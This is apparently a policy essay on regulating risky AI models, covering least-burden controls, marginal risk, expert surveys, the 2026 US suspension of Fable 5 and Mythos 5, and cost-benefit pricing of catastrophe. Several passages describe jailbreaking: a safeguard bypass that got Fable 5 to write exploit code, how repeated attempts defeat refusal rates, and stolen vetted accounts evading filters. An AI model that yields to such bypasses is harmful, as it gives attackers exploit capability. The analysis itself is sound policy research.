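Suppose a regulator had the missing numbers. Without controls, an AI model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. The regulator can choose from the four controls in the table, where every figure is invented.

| Control | Cut in risk | Remaining yearly risk | Yearly burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 60% | 0.40% | $0.2 billion |
| Filters with identity checks | 85% | 0.15% | $0.6 billion |
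| Vetted partners only | 95% | 0.05% | $3 billion |
| Suspension | 97% | 0.03% | $10 billion |

If the regulator tolerates a yearly risk of 0.2%, filters alone are too weak. The other three controls qualify, and identity checks are the least burdensome of them. If it tolerates only 0.1%, identity checks fail too, and the duty requires limiting access to vetted partners. Someone should still ask whether halving the tolerated risk is worth another $2.4 billion a year.

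Now suppose that each cut in risk could be up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than the estimate. For simplicity, every value in that range is equally likely, and anything above 100% counts as 100%. Identity checks might then cut the risk by anything from 70% to 100%, and vetting by anything from 80% to 100%.

| Control | Range of remaining risk | Chance of meeting 0.2% | Chance of meeting 0.1% |
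|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.25–0.55% | 0% | 0% |
| Filters with identity checks | 0–0.30% | 67% | 33% |
| Vetted partners only | 0–0.20% | 100% | 67% |
| Suspension | 0–0.18% | 100% | 73% |

The regulator can no longer tell which control the duty requires until someone decides how sure it must be of meeting the limit. At the 0.2% limit, a regulator that accepts a 60% chance of success would choose identity checks, while one that wants 70% would need vetting. At the 0.1% limit, raising the required chance from 60% to 70% means choosing suspension instead of vetting, which adds $7 billion a year. No control would satisfy a regulator that wants 80%, because even suspension misses the limit about a quarter of the time.

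The ranking of the controls by effectiveness is also uncertain. Identity checks could cut the risk by 95% and vetting by only 85%, in which case the less burdensome control would also be the safer one. Such a reversal is less likely if the errors in the two estimates have a common cause. For example, both controls might depend on the same filter, so a weak filter would make both less effective. Even then, the regulator wouldn't know whether either control met the limit.

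The starting risk matters just as much. If it were 0.5%, filters alone would leave 0.2% and meet the first limit. If it were 2%, identity checks would leave 0.3% and miss that limit. A twofold error in either direction is small when estimating the risk of an event that has never happened, but it changes which controls meet the limit, even when the regulator knows exactly how well each control works.

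### Why the effects are hard to know

Laboratory tests of a filter measure how often it refuses prohibited requests, but a regulator needs to know how often attackers succeed. If a model refuses 91.5% of prohibited requests and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails in one form may fail in most others. The developer may also ban the account before the twentieth try. But an attacker who finds a method that works can share it, and the refusal rate from an earlier test is then a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

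An identity check helps because a banned attacker can't easily open another account. How much it helps depends on whether the same people can defeat both controls. In the invented example, filters stop 60% of the risk, and adding identity checks raises this to 85%, so the checks must stop 62.5% of the risk that gets past the filters (1 − 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.85). But people skilled enough to beat a filter may also be better than average at obtaining a false identity. If the checks stopped only 25% of that risk, the two controls together would stop 70% (1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70), and the remaining risk would be 0.3%, double the regulator's estimate.

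Vetting and filters can fail together because developers relax the filters for approved users. A thief who takes over an approved account bypasses the vetting and also faces weaker filters. Anthropic tries to prevent such takeovers by requiring approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys often. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these precautions work, and one careless partner could undo the benefit of excluding thousands of other applicants.

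None of the four controls affects a copy of the weights that someone has already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But a regulator estimating the effect of suspension also has to consider theft, because if attackers already have a stolen copy, suspension burdens every legitimate user and leaves those attackers with the model.

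### Marginal risk and the lead over open models

Attackers who lose access to one model may turn to another. A regulator should therefore count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models and tools. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if an equally capable one is freely available.

Suppose half of the 1% risk in the example comes from attackers who could switch to an equally capable model that has no controls. The regulator can then reduce only the other half. Identity checks would leave a risk of about 0.58%, vetting 0.53% and suspension 0.52%. None of them comes close to meeting either limit, and suspension is barely safer than identity checks, though it costs $9.4 billion more a year.

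Few models equalled Claude Mythos Preview when it came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about fifteen tests of computer-security skills and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing ways to exploit known flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By September, OpenAI was releasing Astra, which it considered able to find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance. This was earlier than Anthropic had predicted, but OpenAI was only one company, and it did add safeguards.

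Models with public weights matter more for this question, because no one can add controls to them later. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, while the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Mythos and concern general ability. The gap could be wider for a particular dangerous skill, especially if developers remove that skill before publishing the weights.

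If the gap is only a few months, an access restriction mostly gives defenders time, as Project Glasswing was meant to do, and its benefit depends on how they use that time. According to Anthropic, checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the count of 10,000 discoveries overstates how much safer the partners had become. A few months would help much less against a new virus, because a vaccine can take longer than that to develop and distribute.

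Marginal risk can also mislead. If two companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully argue that restricting its own model would achieve nothing, and the public ends up unprotected from both. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. A regulator can avoid the problem by estimating the combined marginal risk of all the models it has power over. It would compare a world in which every hosted model has identity checks with one in which none does, and count only public weights and foreign services, which it can't control, as alternatives.

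### Two surveys of experts

A regulator without measurements could ask experts for estimates. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, consulted 24 US experts on AI technology and policy in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

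The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and they became more sceptical about feasibility over successive rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. They gave these answers more than a year before Mythos and before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, so some of them might answer differently now.

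Experts in an older survey were far more optimistic. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take against four kinds of risk, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective. For filters on requests and answers, the range was 51% to 84%. The 27 measures included identity checks and limits on risky capabilities, but neither was among the eight priorities that Uuk and colleagues drew from the results.

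The two surveys seem to disagree most sharply about audits, but they asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. The RAND experts had to judge whether a measure was desirable and feasible in the United States, where none of that is guaranteed. An expert could believe, without contradiction, that good audits would prevent harm and that Congress would never require them. The samples also differed, with only about 8% of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey coming from industry. Several of that survey's researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

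Even a perfectly representative survey of this kind would not provide the numbers used in the four-control example. If 84% of experts agree that filters are effective against a risk, they may believe that filters cut it by 90% or by 20%. A regulator choosing between filters and identity checks needs an estimate of how much each would reduce the risk, with a range around it, and an estimate of how much each would burden the people it restricts.

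## The 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every user for nineteen days. The government published no estimate of either the model's risk or the restriction's burden. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

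### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on Tuesday 9 June, with Mythos 5 going only to Project Glasswing partners. (Some accounts date Mythos 5 to April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.)

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so, but he added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and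 Nolan, 2026).

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model unless Anthropic obtained a licence. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

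The government may have wanted a complete shutdown all along. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* relays a reporter's account of a conversation in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant the model couldn't be out. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If this second-hand account is right, the nationality rule was a legal way to withdraw the models from everybody.

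### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown explained on Mondaq that this letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

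By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious bypasses. Mythos 5 remained confined to approved US organisations after the export controls ended, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet the executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary reviews of new models and expressly created no licensing requirement.

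### The powers that Commerce used

Commerce cited two legal powers. The first, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows the department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The government has to identify these technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce can then impose interim controls simply by informing a company that it needs a licence. The department does not appear to have announced that it had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through this process.

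The second power is section 744.22 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Commerce used this power against foreign nationals from every country.

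The Act also requires restraint. Under section 4811 of the U.S. Code, the United States should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on its economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for purposes such as limiting other countries' military potential. The section states that one country's controls work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. It also requires the system to be transparent and predictable, and officials may use the Act's powers only to further all of these policies.

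This duty resembles a duty to choose the least burdensome restriction, but it doesn't set the level of protection the restriction must achieve. It is also hard to enforce, because another section exempts decisions under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Why controlling a hosted model was new

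If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, export law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 online receives answers without receiving the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked it.

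Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might transfer the technology indirectly, because a foreign company can train its own model on a very large number of another model's answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. On this reasoning, the legal case for applying the order to Anthropic employees who handled the weights was stronger than the case for applying it to the company's customers.

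Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the courts with nothing to decide.

### Whether the order addressed the threat

Whether an order is lawful does not settle whether it is proportionate. Suitability, the first part of the proportionality test, depends here on which threat the government had in mind.

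Anthropic argued that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. When it repeated the work in Amazon's report, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. All eight models it tried could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 could not have stopped anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers did.

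Anthropic had some outside support. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, described the behaviour in the report as ordinary defensive work. She wrote that she was apparently the only outside expert to have read it. Anthropic had given her the report, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had ties to both sides.

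Officials were worried about capabilities beyond what the report showed. One told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level, according to Nolan. These officials saw the bypass as evidence that the filter could fail, giving users access to a model that could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic's comparison doesn't address this concern, because it shows that other models could handle the flaws in the report, but not what Fable 5 would do with harder ones if somebody found a broader bypass. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had produced no such "universal jailbreak", but admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

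The order was suitable if its aim was to prevent a broader failure of the filter, because attackers cannot use a model that is unavailable to everyone, but it achieved almost nothing if the aim was to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report.

Neither aim explains the ban on Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that already had the capabilities Fable 5's filter was meant to block, so bypassing that filter gave them nothing new. An earlier dispute is a better explanation. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a source close to Anthropic said the company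 had cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request, weeks before the order.

### Whether a milder measure could have worked in time

The government presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A senior official told Politico officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning and had a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. These accounts are compatible if the begging and the deadline both fell on the same Friday.

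A complete fix was impossible in 90 minutes. Anthropic announced its new filter eighteen days after the order but has not said when the filter was ready. Moussouris had predicted any fix would make the model worse at defence, and she was at least partly right, because the filter flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

Closer monitoring could have started immediately. Anthropic already kept Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could have searched three days of records for the bypass and banned anyone who had misused it. This might have shown whether hostile users had found the bypass, but it would not have stopped the next person from trying it.

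A temporary limit on programming tasks looks more promising. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming requests there until the new filter was ready. A filter can recognise programming more easily than it can tell a harmful programming request from a harmless one. Programmers would have lost most of what Fable 5 offered them, but people who used it for other work would have kept it. Neither side has said whether Anthropic could have made the change that evening, so we can't tell whether it was an option on 12 June or only a few days later.

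The government had a milder option for Mythos 5. It had already approved a list of users, so it could have suspended only the organisations it distrusted. The exemption of 26 June did something similar for a set of US organisations, and nothing published suggests that they had become any safer in the two weeks since the ban. On the public evidence, the ban on Mythos 5 therefore fails the necessity test.

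Vetting was less disruptive for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was not yet public, so nobody had to lose access. Most Fable 5 users would have lost access until they were vetted.

Whether Fable 5 had to be withdrawn depends on the level of protection the government wanted. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently provide those, so only withdrawal would have met that demand. But on 30 June the government accepted a filter that blocks one known technique, even though Anthropic openly expected people to find others. The government had evidently decided to tolerate some risk of a bypass. If it had said how much on 12 June, Anthropic would have known what it had to achieve, and the suspension might have been shorter.

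### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though it did not say how many had used it. The model had been out for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. For nineteen days, most users therefore lost only the advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model.

Some users lost more than others. Another article on Mondaq reported that Legion said losing access had significantly affected its business. A British member of parliament said that hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding flaws in critical software, and those abroad waited longer to regain it than the US organisations exempted on 26 June. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* pointed out that many developers who keep users safe are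 not US citizens. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security experts and other technology professionals signed a 14 June open letter asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk. The signatories knew how useful the models were to defenders, but Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of the burden than of the risk.

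Other harms may outlast the suspension. French politicians argued that their country should not depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that AI companies might share less with the government in future. Amazon's staff joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The next company to find a bypass may hesitate to tell officials if that could shut down a partner's product.

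Some of President Trump's allies in the technology industry welcomed the caution, arguing that advanced AI now warranted it, according to an Axios report summarised by the law firm Jones Walker. The suspension was at least easy to reverse, since Anthropic restored Fable 5 within a day of getting permission. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

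Under Alexy's formula, the result depends heavily on the strength of the evidence that the order prevented a serious attack. With the same grades as in the earlier example of refusing all attack code, plausible evidence again gives W = 1, which does not settle the question. If the evidence were certain, W would be 0.5 and the suspension would be justified. If it were merely not evidently false, W would be 2, and users should have kept access to the model.

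### The missing evidence

Outsiders cannot choose between those three scores. Anthropic said that Commerce's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government does not appear to have published Amazon's report or any tests of its own. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, and whether his department had tested them all by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Commerce eventually lifted it on terms negotiated privately, so those terms offer little guidance to the next developer.

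Publishing Amazon's report would show whether the flaws were as minor as Anthropic claims, but officials were more worried about bypasses that nobody had yet found. To assess that risk, outsiders would need to know how far Fable 5, with its filters off, surpassed other models, and how hard testers had found it to get past those filters. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the order would be much harder to defend.

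The most serious and least documented allegation is that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Good evidence of such use would have strengthened the case for shutting Fable 5 down that evening, even though a milder measure might have worked a few days later.

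## How cost-benefit analysis puts a price on catastrophe

A cost-benefit analysis would have required the Commerce Department to put a figure on both the danger it saw in Fable 5 and what users lost when the model went offline. The department did not have to produce either figure. People who favour pricing want officials to express the judgment behind such an order in figures so that others can check it.

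Pricing also makes officials compare one way of saving lives with another. By the EPA's estimates, the money that would save one life through a ban on asbestos roof shingles could save about nine or more through a ban on asbestos gaskets. Officials who refuse to compare lives with money can't see such differences, so they save fewer people.

Putting a price on a catastrophe often supports more protection against it. A regulator can use prices to discover that its level of protection is too low, as happened with the bridge above the chemical works, but it can't learn this from the least-burden duty.

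Harms without a price tend to drop out of cost-benefit analysis. In January 2026 the EPA stopped giving money values to the health benefits of some air pollution rules, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*. The agency said those values had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, though it would still report how far emissions would fall. The *New York Times* accused it in a headline of valuing human life at zero dollars. Mondaq replied that Congress had told the EPA to set air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health, so the change did not rewrite the law. Even so, the EPA's analyses of those rules now list costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes of emissions avoided. The agency could have shown its uncertainty by publishing a wide range of dollar values. Officials who declined to price an AI catastrophe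 would create the same imbalance, because a developer's lost sales already have a price.

### What Circular A-4 requires

The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget director to reinstate it (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes, one of eight outside experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the old version still gives useful guidance but needed updating.

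An agency that follows the Circular first explains why the market has failed to solve the problem. With AI misuse, most victims of an attack are not the developer's customers, so the developer doesn't bear their losses. The agency then describes the baseline, or what would happen without the rule. For an AI restriction, the baseline should include the filters the developer already uses and the rival models attackers could turn to, so that the agency counts only marginal risk.

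The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) next tells agencies to assess the costs and benefits of each available alternative, including not regulating at all. The agency estimates the effects of each alternative, converts them into money where it can, and discounts future effects. Discounting treats a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today.

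The 2003 Circular uses yearly discount rates of 3% and 7%. A loss of $10 trillion in fifty years counts as about $2.3 trillion today at 3%, but about $340 billion at 7%. The 2023 draft proposed 1.7%, which would have made the same loss count as $4.3 trillion. Cordes thought that rate too low and too precise, and suggested 3% with alternatives on either side. The rate hardly affects the estimated value of a restriction that prevents attacks in the coming year, but it matters much more for safety research whose benefits might come decades later.

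The Circular also tells agencies to focus on effects that "accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. An agency's main total could therefore leave out most of a pandemic's victims, as well as a British hospital that lost access to an AI model.

Under the 2003 version, agencies analyze catastrophes the same way as any other uncertain harm. If a rule would have effects of $1 billion or more a year, the agency should estimate how likely different costs and benefits are. If the science is too uncertain for that, the agency may describe several scenarios without giving their probabilities. It should also describe important effects that it can't price and work out how large they would have to be to change the result.

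Some agencies can skip the analysis. Under an April 2026 rule, the Department of Transportation must either compare costs and benefits or explain why the expected impact or the need for safety makes that unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*. The department can still adopt a rule whose estimated costs exceed its benefits, but it has to justify doing so. Some critics want exemptions for whole fields. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that rules on taxes and benefits should be exempt because the required analysis gives too little useful guidance, according to *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026).

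### The value of a statistical life

To price deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of a town's 10,000 residents would pay $1,300 for a measure that cut his or her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer resident would die:

VSL = $1,300 / (1/10,000) = $13 million

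The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much people value small reductions in their risk of death, not a price they have put on certain death. A regulator multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths that a rule should prevent on average.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Prices and incomes have risen since then, so $13 million is a reasonable round figure now.

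The wage method assumes that workers know the risks of their jobs and could find safer ones. A roofer with no other offer may accept danger for very little extra pay, which would make the VSL too low. People may also fear some deaths more than others. The EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, and Shulman and Thornley would extend this to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. A separate problem is whether a price for small risks still holds when the loss is very large.

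### Pricing the four controls

The regulator in the earlier example faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and has four possible controls. As the council did for its bridge, it can add each control's burden to the expected loss that remains, and pick the control with the lowest total. For example, identity checks impose a burden of $0.6 billion and leave a 0.15% risk. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the total for identity checks is $0.6 billion + 0.0015 × $1 trillion = $2.1 billion.

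| Control | Total if the catastrophe costs $1 trillion | Total if it costs $10 trillion | Total if it costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Filters | $4.2 billion | $40.2 billion | $400.2 billion |
| Filters with identity checks | **$2.1 billion** | $15.6 billion | $150.6 billion |
| Vetted partners only | $3.5 billion | **$8 billion** | $53 billion |
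| Suspension | $10.3 billion | $13 billion | **$40 billion** |

As the loss from a catastrophe grows, the best choice changes from identity checks to vetting and then to suspension. Vetting costs $2.4 billion a year more than identity checks and lowers the yearly risk by another 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money if the loss exceeds $2.4 billion / 0.001 = $2.4 trillion. Suspension costs $7 billion a year more than vetting and lowers the risk by only another 0.02 points, so it is worth the extra money only if the loss exceeds $7 billion / 0.0002 = $35 trillion.

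At $13 million per death, these switching points correspond to about 185,000 and 2.7 million deaths. Nobody can say with confidence whether an AI-assisted attack would kill 100,000 people or three million. The choice therefore depends mostly on the size of the loss, which the regulator knows least about. An error of 20% in all the burdens would move each switching point by only 20%, but estimates of the loss can differ by a factor of a hundred.

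The calculation is still useful, because vetting remains the cheapest option across an almost fifteenfold range of losses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is well inside that range. A regulator worried about an attack on that scale would choose vetting if it estimated the yearly probability at between 0.15% and 2.2%. Officials who disagreed about the probability could therefore still agree on vetting, as long as all their estimates fell within those limits.

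The case for suspension is much more fragile, because it depends on suspension cutting the risk by 97% when vetting cuts it by 95%. If suspension cut the risk by 99%, the upper switching point would fall to $17.5 trillion. If it worked no better than vetting, no loss would be large enough to justify the extra $7 billion.

Rival models also weaken the case for strict controls. If half the risk came from attackers who could switch to an uncontrolled model, both switching points would double, to $4.8 trillion and $70 trillion. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how this problem grows. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper for others to reproduce, so more people have a reason to acquire it. A restriction's benefit can therefore shrink while its burden on legitimate users stays the same, so a regulator would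 need to repeat the calculation regularly. The framework is deliberately simplified and can't predict how soon the benefit will shrink for a particular model.

### Break-even analysis

When a regulator can't estimate a benefit, it can ask how large the benefit would need to be. Suppose a restriction costs $5 billion and guards against an attack that would kill a million people. At $13 million per death, the attack would cost $13 trillion, so the restriction repays itself if it lowers the probability by

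$5 billion / $13 trillion ≈ 0.04 percentage points,

or about 1 in 2,600. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the restriction has to lower the probability by almost 4 percentage points.

The same restriction would cost more than it saved if it prevented an incident at the 50-death threshold in the US bills, even if the incident were certain to happen without it. Fifty deaths are valued at $650 million, and another $1 billion in property damage would bring the total to only $1.65 billion. The restriction would have to prevent at least 385 deaths to cover its cost through lives saved alone. If lawmakers used the bills' minimum harm to justify restrictions of this size, the restrictions would often cost far more than they saved.

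Break-even analysis requires people to agree only on whether the restriction would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.04 percentage points, not on the exact probability. If the total risk is 1%, the restriction has to remove about 4% of it, and many people would believe a competent filter could do that. But if the total risk is 0.01%, even removing all of it would not be enough. So experts whose estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of a hundred would still disagree about the restriction.

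A RAND report published in October 2025 applies similar reasoning to AI policy more widely, exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. The answer can differ for each approach. An access restriction burdens users every year, even if no one attempts an attack. Much of the cost of a response, such as mass-producing a vaccine, arises only after an attack begins. Response therefore looks better when attacks are unlikely, unless it would come too late to save most of the victims. However, listing the conditions doesn't show that any of them holds. An agency that wanted a restriction could publish its break-even figure and simply assert that the true figure was higher.

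### What governments should spend on preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley go further and estimate the probabilities. They argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17% a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, and the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

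Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Their most cautious calculation is:

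- American lives saved on average: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500
- Value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion
- Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years: $646 billion

With the figures they consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is over 20 times the cost. The argument does not count benefits to people who might live in the distant future. They estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

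The weakest input is the claim that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. That is roughly 3% of the total risk if the total is 1.85%, which seems achievable. But if Ord's figures are ten times too high, the package would have to remove about a third of the risk.

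The result also depends on the value given to a year of healthy life. American researchers often use $50,000 per year as the limit for medical spending. Shulman and Thornley reject that figure as outdated and calculate that at $100,000 the benefit would be $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000 it would be $206 billion, and the package would cost more than it is worth on the cautious assumptions.

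Their argument about pandemics is stronger because it uses a historical record. Pandemics as damaging as Covid have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. One event a century is limited evidence, but it is more than exists for AI catastrophes, which have no historical record. AI also accounts for over half of Ord's estimated risk but at most $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion itemised cost. The package could pay for itself through vaccines and monitoring even if the AI research achieved nothing.

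The calculation also concerns public spending, which taxpayers fund collectively, so a regulator would have to estimate separately what people lose when a restriction denies them access.

### Jones on existential risk from AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the risk from AI alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, values each existing life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This exceeds annual US output per person, which Quality Digest puts at around $86,000. If the risk will materialise over the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones also builds a fuller model, which justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion, in most of the scenarios he considers. Like Shulman and Thornley, he gets this result without valuing future generations.

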